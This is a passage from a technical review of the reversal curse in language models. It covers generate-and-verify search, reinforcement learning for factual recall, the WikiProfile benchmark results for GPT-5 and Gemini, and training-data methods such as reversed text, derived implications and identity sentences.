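Generate-and-verify succeeds only if the model proposes the right name, recognizes it, and has not already accepted a wrong one. If it stops at the first name it accepts, its chance of success is roughly

P(success) = p × a × (1 − f)ⁿ,

where p is the chance that it proposes the right name, a is the chance that it accepts that name, f is the chance that it accepts any given wrong name, and n is the number of wrong names it considers first.

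Suppose the model has a 60% chance of proposing the right name and an 80% chance of accepting it. Suppose also that it considers 39 wrong names first and has a 1% chance of accepting each. The chance that it rejects all 39 is 0.99³⁹, or about 68%. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.99³⁹, or about 32%.

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes. They are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

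| Case | Proposes right name | Accepts right name | Accepts each wrong name | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60% | 80% | 1% | 32% |
| Always proposes the right name | 100% | 80% | 1% | 54% |
| Always recognizes the right name | 60% | 100% | 1% | 41% |
| Never accepts a wrong name | 60% | 80% | 0% | 48% |
| Accepts wrong names more often | 60% | 80% | 5% | 6% |

As the last row shows, a model that correctly rejects 95% of wrong names will still usually accept at least one when it checks 39 of them. Larger searches require even more accurate checking, consistent with the earlier calculation using Bayes' rule.

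Chaudhry and colleagues blame the low accuracy partly on unreliable checking and partly on the model's need to generate the right name before checking it. They don't report how often each problem occurs. Counting how often the right name appears in the reasoning, and how often the model then rejects it, would show which matters more.

Research on real-world facts also suggests that false statements in the reasoning hurt accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on two sets of questions. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference is probably because harder questions lead to both false statements and wrong answers. But a smaller gap remained when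 the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

### Reinforcement learning for real-world facts

No other group seems to have published a replication of these reversal experiments. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) did similar work on real-world facts. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model, to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA without looking anything up. Exact answers earned the full reward, and longer responses that contained the answer earned half. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

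The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The middle column gives results for a version that Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned on the original model's successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on its successful reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
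| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The model improved most on trivia and somewhat on three other kinds of questions. The small change on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, was not statistically significant.

The trained model did not appear to search its memory more thoroughly than the original. When asked who wrote the stories in "Plain Tales From The Hills", the original model reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Abdul Hamid, while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". On TriviaQA, the trained model's reasoning averaged 55 tokens when it found the answer and 227 when it didn't. At 25 tokens per candidate, 55 tokens is enough to check about two names, so most of the successes probably did not come from a long search.

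Some of the gain may therefore come from better direct recall. Ma and Hewitt did not test reinforcement learning without reasoning, but Yang and colleagues did and found large improvements, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Given 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually produce the same answers, so the training seems mainly to have made correct but improbable answers more likely.

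This would not be enough for a strict reversal. Ma and Hewitt's method shows why. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and the training compares the reward for each attempt with the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and becomes more probable. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A lucky guess about an invented celebrity could teach the model that one answer but would not help with the others, because the facts are unrelated. To improve on new strict reversals, the model has to learn a general procedure such as generate-and-verify.

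Ma and Hewitt did not test reverse questions separately. The Kipling question goes from a title to a person, like the question about who directed "A Journey Through Time". But the model may have read about Kipling and his stories in both orders, so its success does not show that it reversed a fact.

A later study, *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to draw out facts a model had stored. It gave the model a question and some relevant but incomplete facts, and trained it to write down the missing links. A second model then tried to answer, and the first earned a reward if the second succeeded. More than 80% of the added links contained true information that did not follow from the facts provided. After further training to answer on its own, Qwen2.5-7B reached 43.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 33.2% for the original model with ordinary chain-of-thought.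 These results are more evidence that models can learn to write out useful links between facts, but none of the study's seven benchmarks tested reversal.

Researchers can sort real-world questions by direction if they know the text in which a model probably learned each fact. Calderon and colleagues did this with facts from Wikipedia and found that thinking helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions than on direct ones.

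## Frontier models on real-world facts

In 2023, before the release of models trained to think at length, GPT-4 recalled some well-known facts in only one direction. GPT-5 later showed a much smaller gap on facts from Wikipedia, and thinking nearly closed it. These tests are closer to ordinary use than the ones with invented celebrities, but they are harder to interpret because outside researchers can't check how often, or in which direction, each fact appeared in the training data.

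### GPT-4 on parents, novels and Bible verses

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It named the parent in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Even the 33% is a generous count, because GPT-4 got ten tries at each question, to allow for parents with several children, and needed only one correct answer.

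GPT-4's 79% score covers all the questions about parents, while its 33% score covers only the pairs in which it had already named the parent. On those pairs, its forward score is 100% by construction. Selecting facts this way can create a gap where none exists. For example, suppose a model gets 60% of questions right in each direction, and success in one direction is unrelated to success in the other. On the pairs where it named the parent, it would score 100% forward and 60% in reverse.

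But selection can't explain the whole gap here. Even if GPT-4 could have named the child in every excluded pair, its reverse score over all pairs would be 0.79 × 33% + 21%, or about 47%, still far below 79%.

Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on. They suspect that this text seldom named the parent before the celebrity. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could have prevented some correct answers. They therefore tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found that these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

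*Physics of Language Models* gives a starker example. Given a sentence from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time.

GPT-4 could find a preceding Bible verse, however, by writing out three steps:

1. Write the number of the given verse, such as 9:5.
2. Subtract one to get 9:4.
3. Recite verse 9:4.

The first step goes from a verse to its number, and the last goes from a number to its verse. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that GPT-4 can do both because Bible texts on the internet have numbers both before and after the verses. Ordinary training on such text teaches the model the association in each direction. Sentences in a novel have no numbers, so the same method can't be used for them. Allen-Zhu and Li offer these tests only as illustrations, since GPT-4 might have seen some of the questions in training.

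### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts, wrote the questions, and used Google Search to look for questions with more than one right answer. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions failed this check.

A question is forward if it gives the name that comes first in the article and the answer is the second name, and reverse if it gives the second name and the answer is the first. For example, one article introduces the Scottish band Love and Money and then says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The forward question is which bassist formed Love and Money with the former Friends Again members, and the reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with them.

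Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. The model sees the article up to the point where "Bobby Paterson" should appear, and must either continue the text or answer a question about what comes next.
- Four test recall without the article. Two are forward and two are reverse, with one of each in wording close to the article and one in everyday wording.
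- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

A model answers every question eight times. Its score on a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out the few answers that are only partly right or that don't attempt the question. The model passes if g is above 0.5. To count as encoded, a fact needs a pass on either of the first two questions, always without thinking. To count as recalled in one direction, it needs a pass on both wordings in that direction.

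The researchers tested 13 models, with and without thinking. Seven were versions of Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 trained to think. The other six, from the GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 families, wrote a chain-of-thought only when the prompt asked for one. The main grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with a second grader, based on GPT-5, on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

### What thinking did for GPT-5

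GPT-5 had encoded about 95% of the facts. Without thinking, it recalled 82.9% of these in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking raised forward recall by about 12 points and reverse recall by about 19, so the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

The scores with thinking are slightly too high. A fact counts as recalled if the model recalled it either with or without thinking, and models sometimes fail with thinking on facts they could recall without it.

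Analysing only encoded facts could also favour the forward direction, because the encoding questions have the same answers as the forward questions. This resembles the selection problem with GPT-4 and the celebrities. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places. Reverse questions remained harder, and thinking still reduced the gap.

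The researchers say that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest, which is true in percentage points. But a model with more failures also has more to gain, so the table shows the share of failures that thinking fixed. It covers GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers compared on facts from rarely and frequently visited Wikipedia pages.

| Model and facts | Recalled without thinking | Points added by thinking | Share of failures fixed |
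|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, forward questions | 82.9% | 12 | 70% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74.0% | 19 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular pages | 84.6% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rarely visited pages | 63.3% | 20.1 | 55% |

Thinking fixed nearly the same share of GPT-5's failures in both directions, and the small difference could come from rounding. Thinking therefore seems to have helped GPT-5 recall facts in general, and the gap between directions shrank mostly because fewer failures remained. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't suggest a special skill at reversing facts.

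Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts in reverse than forward. Thinking narrowed the gap substantially for the strongest models, but not for the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. With chain-of-thought, the larger Gemma 3 models were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly consistently. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures, and models trained to think also improved on both.

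So training to think may matter more than the extra text, which would help explain why Guo and colleagues' worked examples helped LLaMA-7B so little. Calderon and colleagues caution that the model families also differ in size and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

Making models larger did not by itself solve the problem. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share it had encoded but couldn't recall, even with chain-of-thought, rose from 13% to 32%. Newer models did not always do better either. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 passed all four recall questions on 57% of the facts, compared with 62% for GPT-5.

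GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were the newest models in the study. Calderon and colleagues summarized the work in August 2026 without adding results for later models.

### Are the facts stored in both directions?

Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models know each association in both directions.

But as with the invented celebrities, the model could get the same scores through forward lookups from the options. The forward question names the band Love and Money, and the reverse question lists it as an option, so in both cases the model can start from the band and recall Bobby Paterson.

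A model can also rule out wrong options. The four options for the reverse question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. According to the question, the founders had already left Friends Again, so that option is unlikely to be correct.

Pure luck is a poor explanation because the researchers shuffled the options each time, and random guessing would get more than half of a model's eight answers right only about 2.7% of the time. The models had clearly learned something that distinguished the right option, but it could have been the forward fact.

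The encoding tests don't help either, since they test only the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues didn't make a reverse version, because the text before the gap often includes the answer. So the finding that GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts means that it could complete 95% of them when prompted in the article's order.

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal representations of models that had learned to answer reverse questions through different training objectives. They found little evidence of a single representation that worked in both directions. The forward and reverse versions of a fact looked more like separate entries. The study didn't include the models in WikiProfile, but it shows that correct answers in both directions don't imply a single two-way memory.

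Much better evidence supports the narrower conclusion that models often fail to recall a fact they have stored. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether they stored the fact once or twice.

### How thinking helps a model remember

Most of these questions need no calculation or long chain of logic, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman and colleagues studied this with two versions of Gemini 2.5 and the open model Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, of which 903 needed only one fact, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. They did not separate forward from reverse questions, so their results concern recall in general.

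The researchers found no sign that thinking helped more with complex SimpleQA questions than with simple ones, although the small number of complex questions makes the comparison imprecise. The result suggests that breaking a question into parts was not the main benefit of thinking, and the researchers looked for other causes.

One way reasoning helped was by giving the model extra computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." improved its answers to SimpleQA questions and raised its accuracy on EntityQuestions from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode did not account for the whole gain. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

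Filler of any length helped less than real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too. Much of that content consisted of facts related to the question. To test whether these facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model. Even with thinking switched off, the model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming.

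In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly ended with Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It also answered correctly without thinking when the researchers gave it the facts from this list, minus the answer. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

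The model can recite a memorized list from the beginning until it reaches the answer, as it can with the digits of π. It has no such list to recite when the question is about an isolated invented fact.

Priming is also risky because the model may invent the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were less often correct when the reasoning contained a false statement. They also simulated keeping only the attempts whose reasoning stated facts and contained no false ones. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filtering required a separate model with web search to check the facts, so a model working from memory alone could not simply do the same.

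Calderon and colleagues also conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have encoded. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those it had not encoded. They add that each fact takes only one step to recall, so a model shouldn't need to infer it from others.

This argument is weaker for reverse questions. If a model has stored a fact only in the forward direction, reversing it may take several steps, such as proposing names and checking them. This method also works much better for encoded facts, because each check is a forward lookup. A model that can't continue "Love and Money was formed by" with the right names can't confirm that Love and Money is the answer. Both explanations therefore predict the pattern found by Calderon and colleagues, who acknowledge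 that it doesn't rule out inference.

### Why GPT-5 does so much better than models trained on invented facts

Fine-tuned models that answered directly scored about 0% on reverse questions about invented celebrities, while GPT-5, without thinking, recalled 74% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded when asked in reverse. Most of the difference between the two kinds of experiment therefore does not come from chain-of-thought. Thinking raised GPT-5's reverse recall by a further 19 points, and an explanation has to account for both this gain and the high starting point.

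WikiProfile defines a fact's direction by its order in a single article, but a model's training text may also contain the fact in the opposite order. For example, a page about Bobby Paterson could name him first and the band afterwards. A question that the benchmark classifies as reverse would then require only ordinary forward recall from the model. Berglund and colleagues expected this, noting that large training sets often repeat useful information in different orders, which can hide the curse.

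This is the most natural explanation for the 74%. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments support the mechanism, since their models learned to go from attributes to names once the training text gave some attributes before the name. But Calderon and colleagues did not control or measure how often the training data stated each fact in reverse, so we can't tell from WikiProfile how much of the 74% comes from such mentions. They cite work by He and colleagues that links the asymmetry to how often each entity appears in the training data.

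Reverse mentions in the training data might also explain some of the gain from thinking. If a model had read the reverse version of a fact only a few times, it might have stored that version too weakly to recall immediately. Extra computation or related facts could then help the model recall it without having to reverse the forward version.

A model can use related facts about a real band, such as its members, albums and history, as another route to its name. For example, the reverse question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again. A model could recall that James Grant was in Friends Again, and then that he went on to form Love and Money. This would be a non-strict reversal, in which every step goes forward.

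The design of Calderon and colleagues' benchmark makes such routes more likely. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a reverse question that gave only the festival would have several answers. Their example therefore adds the director and asks which film by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. This gives the model a second starting point, since it could recall Cortellesi's films and check where each one premiered.

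Chaudhry and colleagues tested this explanation with invented facts, and their model did much better when other facts led to the answer than on strict reversals. The explanation is plausible but untested for the Wikipedia facts, because Calderon and colleagues did not separate strict reversals from other cases.

Some names are easy to guess, because a model is more likely to propose a famous name than an obscure one, and clues in the question can narrow the candidates to a short list. The instructions for writing WikiProfile questions include a fact about Gordon Lightfoot, a Canadian singer-songwriter. The reverse question asks which of his albums came out in 1971. A model could list his albums and recall each one's year until it reached *Summer Side of Life*. At 25 tokens per candidate, checking 20 albums would take about 500 tokens.

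Calderon and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer with an educated guess. They used a language model to filter out questions whose answers were easy to predict, but this filter did not test whether a long search could find an answer. Gekhman and colleagues report that models often list candidate answers when reasoning about factual questions, which is at least part of what a search requires. They did not measure how often these lists led to correct answers on reverse questions.

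Thinking fixed 73% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on popular pages but only 55% on rarely visited ones, which fits this explanation if well-known names are easier to propose and check. But the figures include both forward and reverse questions, and popular facts probably also have more reverse mentions and more related facts, so we can't use this difference to distinguish between the three explanations.

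Fame alone does not ensure that a model can identify a person from a parent's name. Tom Cruise is very famous, yet GPT-4 could not name him when given his mother's name. Her name gives no hint that her son is an actor, so it does little to narrow the search. A model that thought for long enough might go through famous people and recall each one's mother, which would take roughly 25,000 tokens for the 1,000 celebrities in that experiment.

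These explanations can all be true, and together they reconcile the two sets of results. The invented celebrities have no reverse mentions, no related facts and no fame. Their names form a closed list only because the experimenters kept the dataset small. Without those aids, a model can only guess and check, which remained unreliable even after Chaudhry and colleagues' training.

Even with the aids, thinking doesn't always let a model recall a fact it has encoded. GPT-5 had encoded another 12% of the WikiProfile facts but, with thinking, failed at least one of the four recall questions about each, in one direction or the other.

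If reverse mentions account for most of GPT-5's success, developers can add facts stated in the missing direction to the training data themselves, rather than rely on internet text to include them.

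## Changing the training data: reversed text, derived facts and added identities

If the training text also puts the film before the director, "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" becomes a forward question, and the model can answer it without inverse search. When Zhu and colleagues trained their small models on sentences about fathers and sons in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical. But ordinary text often gives a fact in only one order because, as *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* points out, many facts appear on the internet rarely or only once.

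Researchers have tried to fill this gap by reversing the training text, having a model write out what the text implies, and adding sentences of the form "A is A". Each method can raise reverse accuracy well above zero. It matters whether a method teaches the model a general rule of reversal or only adds a second stored association for each fact. A model that had learned the rule could learn a new fact in one order and then answer questions about it in both. Without the rule, developers have to apply the method to every fact separately.

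Berglund and colleagues trained on paraphrases and found that adding more text in the same order doesn't help. A paraphrase such as "Daphne Barrington, who directed 'A Journey Through Time'" gives the model more training in producing the film's title from her name, but none in producing her name from the title.

### Training on reversed text

In reverse training, the developer makes a reversed copy of each text, shuffles the copies in with the originals and trains the model on all of them by ordinary next-token prediction. The model still reads from left to right. The table shows how three kinds of reversal could change the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time".

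| Method | Reversed copy |
|---|---|
| Word reversal | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne |
| Entity-preserving reversal | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington |
| Random-segment reversal | Journey Through Time / director of A / is the / Daphne Barrington |

A fourth method, token reversal, resembles word reversal but also reverses the order of the pieces within longer words. Entity-preserving reversal needs a program that detects names and titles so that it can keep their words in order. Random-segment reversal needs no such program because it cuts the text into segments of random length, up to a chosen maximum, with a special marker (shown here as a slash) between them. The cuts change each time the model trains on the text.

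In all these copies, the film comes before the director, so the model has to predict the director from the film. The copies don't teach the model false facts, because their odd word order shows that the text is reversed. The researchers compare reversed text to a second language. The method works only if what the model learns from reversed text carries over to questions in normal English.

They first tested this with 10,000 pairs of code names. They trained on every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, then tested on the missing reversals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

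| Training method | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100.0 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Ordinary training failed completely, although the model had seen 5,000 pairs in both orders and could in principle have learned the rule from them. Word reversal worked for short names but not for long ones, probably because it teaches the model to write "Barrington Daphne" when the correct answer is "Daphne Barrington", and longer names are harder to put back in order. Reversing the text in segments avoids this problem if the segments are long enough to hold the whole name.

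### What the reversed biographies taught

The researchers, who included Allen-Zhu, also applied reverse training to the 100,000 invented biographies from his work with Li. The table shows the percentage of people the models identified correctly from different sets of clues. These models learned the biographies and the questions together.

| Training method | Full name from all six facts | Full name from major, university and employer | Full name from birth date | Last name from all six facts |
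|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Word reversal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 99.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.8 | 80.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Entity-preserving reversal, which keeps names intact, took inverse search from impossible to nearly perfect when the question gave all six facts. It was less robust with fewer facts. A model trained this way on the biographies first and the questions afterwards identified only 23.9% of people from their major, university and employer.

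The failure on birth dates suggests that the models had learned to produce a name from a full set of attributes, not to reverse facts in general. They could still give a person's birth date when asked about that person. Given how many people share a date, a model that could reverse this fact should have named the right person about half the time, but none could. In a reversed biography, Anya's name comes near the end, after all her attributes, and the researchers explain that the model links the name to all of them jointly. It was not trained to produce her name from the date alone.

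The last-name scores fit this explanation. The model trained with word reversal, which puts the last name first, could give last names but not full names. The model trained with entity-preserving reversal could give full names but not last names alone, because it had learned to produce "Forger" only after "Anya Briar".

### Reversing new facts and whole training sets

For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on facts about invented celebrities. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the right answer.

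| Fine-tuning | Name first, forward | Name first, reverse | Description first, forward | Description first, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 79.0 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 6.0 |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 78.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Both methods made reverse questions about name-first facts easy, with almost no loss on forward questions. Description-first facts were harder, since a reverse question about them asks for the description. Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact but still scrambles a phrase such as "the composer of". Random segments worked better when they were long enough to hold most of a description. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising the maximum segment length from 5 to 25 tokens improved the score on reverse questions about description-first facts from 10.7% to 70.7%.

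The researchers also pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text in both directions, then fine-tuned it on the celebrity facts in their original order only. It scored 0.0% on reverse questions about name-first facts and 0.3% on those about description-first facts. When they fine-tuned the same pretrained model with entity-preserving reversal, it scored 78.3% on the name-first facts. Pretraining on reversed text therefore did not enable the model to reverse new facts it had read in only one order. Most of the pretraining text used word reversal, which handles long names poorly, so a different mixture might do better. But the result is still strong evidence that reverse training does not teach a general rule for reversing facts.

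The extra training that reversal requires is easiest to see in pretraining. The researchers trained models on a trillion tokens of text forwards and the same trillion reversed, then compared them with two ordinary models. The data-matched model was trained on the same trillion tokens forwards only, so it had the same text but half the training. The compute-matched model was trained on two trillion tokens forwards, so it had the same amount of training but twice as much text.

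| Pretraining | Names the celebrity from a parent, one attempt | Same, best of ten attempts | Average on nine standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, data-matched | 0.8 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary, compute-matched | 0.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Mostly word reversal, some entity-preserving | 3.6 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 1.6 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

The data-matched comparison applies to a developer who has run out of text. In that comparison, random-segment reversal raised the benchmark average by 1.3 points, so the reversed copies did no harm and may have helped. A developer with plenty of text but limited computing power would do slightly better on these benchmarks by training on new text instead.

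The gains on real celebrities are much smaller than those on invented ones. The model named the celebrity in 3.6% of cases, which is about four times the rate of the ordinary models but still very poor. The researchers attribute this to the small model and the lack of fine-tuning, and accuracy was still rising when training stopped. They also used entity-preserving reversal on only 5% of the text, because running the name detector on all of it would have taken a lot of compute. The experiments don't show how well the method would work in a model the size of GPT-5.

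### Cutting sentences into meaningful units

After finding that worked examples of reasoning hardly helped, Guo and colleagues tried changing the word order. They first used token reversal on the data about celebrities and their parents, presenting each sentence in normal or reversed order with equal probability, but reverse accuracy stayed low.

Their own method uses a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to cut each sentence into its smallest meaningful units. For the running example, these might be "Daphne Barrington", "is", "the director of" and "A Journey Through Time". Each time the sentence comes up in training, the method picks one of three versions at random:

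- the original order;
- the units in reverse order;
- the units in a random order.

Tags mark the reversed and shuffled versions. The words within each unit stay in order, so whenever Daphne Barrington's name comes after the film, the model is trained to write the name correctly.

The table gives average accuracy on the four reverse questions for each training sentence, where A is the celebrity and B is the parent.

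| Training sentence | Original order only | With token reversal | With meaningful units |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A's father is B" | 6.3 | 10.3 | 95.3 |
| "A is B's child" | 1.4 | 6.4 | 93.8 |
| "B is A's father" | 3.4 | 8.9 | 85.7 |
| "B's child is A" | 0.9 | 5.2 | 80.4 |

The lower average in the last row comes mainly from two questions that ask who A's father or mother is. Accuracy on these was about 64%, compared with about 97% on the other two. As before, the training sentence usually doesn't show whether B is the father or the mother, and reordering it can't add that information.

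The method raised accuracy at naming an invented celebrity from a description to 100%, up from 0%. On the instructions about how to answer questions, it raised reverse accuracy from 3% to 87% but lowered forward accuracy from 100% to 90%. The average forward score of the model trained on "B is A's father" also fell, from 97.5% to 89.2%. Some loss of forward accuracy is unsurprising, since the model sees each sentence in its original order only a third of the time. Unlike reverse training, the method doesn't double the amount of training.

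Guo and colleagues also compared meaningful units with chunks of a fixed number of words. When the answer was a person's name, splitting the text into meaningful units made little difference as long as the chunks were long enough. Single words gave 18.3%, five-word chunks 96.7% and meaningful units 95.3%. Meaning mattered more for longer answers. On the question-answering instructions, meaningful units reached 87% in reverse, while the best fixed length reached 52%. So token-level shuffling fails mostly because it breaks up the answer, and a developer who needs only names could use fixed-length chunks, which are easier to produce.

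*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* criticizes the method for depending on the segmenting model and its prompt, and for requiring extra computation. Guo and colleagues tested it only in fine-tuning on short texts, so it is unclear how well it would work on the long documents used in pretraining. All their test questions concern facts the model had seen in shuffled form. A second route to each fact would be enough to produce high scores on these questions, so the scores don't show that the model had learned a rule.

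### Training on what the documents imply

A language model can also write the missing sentences in normal English. Given "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" in its prompt, it can write "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", which a developer can then add to the training data.

The model does this reasoning before training, while the whole fact is in its prompt, instead of when it answers a question. Written reasoning can therefore help with strict reversals, as long as the model then trains on the result.

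*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) tested an early version of this idea with Llama-2-7B. The model generated statements that followed from each training fact and was then trained on them. The prompt used to generate the statements came from a different task and wasn't designed to produce reversals.

| Training facts | Forward, ordinary | Forward, with implications | Reverse, ordinary | Reverse, with implications |
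|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity, then parent | 95.3 | 87.9 | 2.2 | 48.3 |
| Name, then description | 83.7 | 81.3 | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Description, then name | 99.7 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 15.7 |

The gains were large for parents but modest for the invented celebrities. Akyürek and colleagues note that a prompt tailored to this test could trivially regenerate all the test examples. The scores may therefore be low because the model often wrote other implications instead of the reversal.

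Lampinen and colleagues used a local prompt to give the model one sentence at a time and ask for rephrasings and inferences. They tailored this prompt by including examples of reversals, such as going from "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". Their global prompt contains the whole training set followed by one document, with an instruction to write out that document's consequences using all the others. The model can reverse the fact about Daphne Barrington with the local prompt, and with the global prompt it can also combine facts from different documents.

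After fine-tuning on the added text, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on reverse questions about the invented celebrities rose from near zero to close to 100%, about the same as with the whole dataset in the prompt. Fine-tuning with added inferences did better than putting the dataset in the prompt on comparisons between invented things such as femp and glon, and on many of the tests on the invented hierarchy. The smaller version of the model also benefited.

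Augmented training also worked better when the researchers split documents into separate sentences. They suggest that if a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns less from the second. This would particularly affect reversals, because if Daphne Barrington's name appears earlier in the document, the model can copy it instead of recalling it from the film.

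These results don't show that the model learned to reverse facts by itself, because the added text probably contained many of the test facts in the order that the questions needed. Chaudhry and colleagues left augmentation out of their celebrity test because adding the reversals would have put the answers in the training data. In their hierarchy experiments, the benefit disappeared on facts that they had not augmented, as expected if augmentation gives the model a second route only to the facts it covers. Augmentation may still be enough for a developer who only wants a model to answer questions about a known set of documents.

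Chaudhry and colleagues also object that this kind of augmentation is tied to particular tasks and scales badly. The developer has to anticipate which inferences people will need and then generate them for every document. The global prompt is especially compute-intensive. A set of 3,600 documents of 25 tokens each has 90,000 tokens, so a model that reads the whole set again for each document would read 324 million. With ten times as many documents, it would read a hundred times as many tokens. Reusing the model's processing of the shared text would avoid much of this computation, but the whole set would still have to fit in the prompt. The local prompt avoids this limit because it includes only one sentence at a time.

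Generated text can also contain mistakes. If a model wrongly infers "glon are more dangerous than femp" and then trains on it, it learns a false fact. Akyürek and colleagues therefore have the model check whether its statements are consistent with one another and likely to be true. Mechanical reversal avoids this risk because it adds no new statements.

### Adding sentences of the form "A is A"

Ma and colleagues' identity bridge adds sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", to training data that includes "Alice's husband is Bob". A one-layer transformer trained on this data can answer who Bob's wife is, even though none of the sentences puts Bob before Alice.

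The model reads a name and a relation, and gives each possible answer y the score

score(y) = ½W(y, name) + ½W(y, relation),

where W is the model's table of weights. Many different tables would fit the training facts. With small training steps, gradient descent tends towards one with a low nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours tables in which many rows follow the same pattern.

This part of the table shows the effect for one couple. Each cell gives the extra score that a name in the question adds to an answer, compared with other people's names.

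| Possible answer | "Alice" in the question | "Bob" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | a (identity) | g (reverse fact) |
| Bob | c (forward fact) | d (identity) |

For a table with two rows and two columns, the nuclear norm is

√(a² + g² + c² + d² + 2|ad − gc|).

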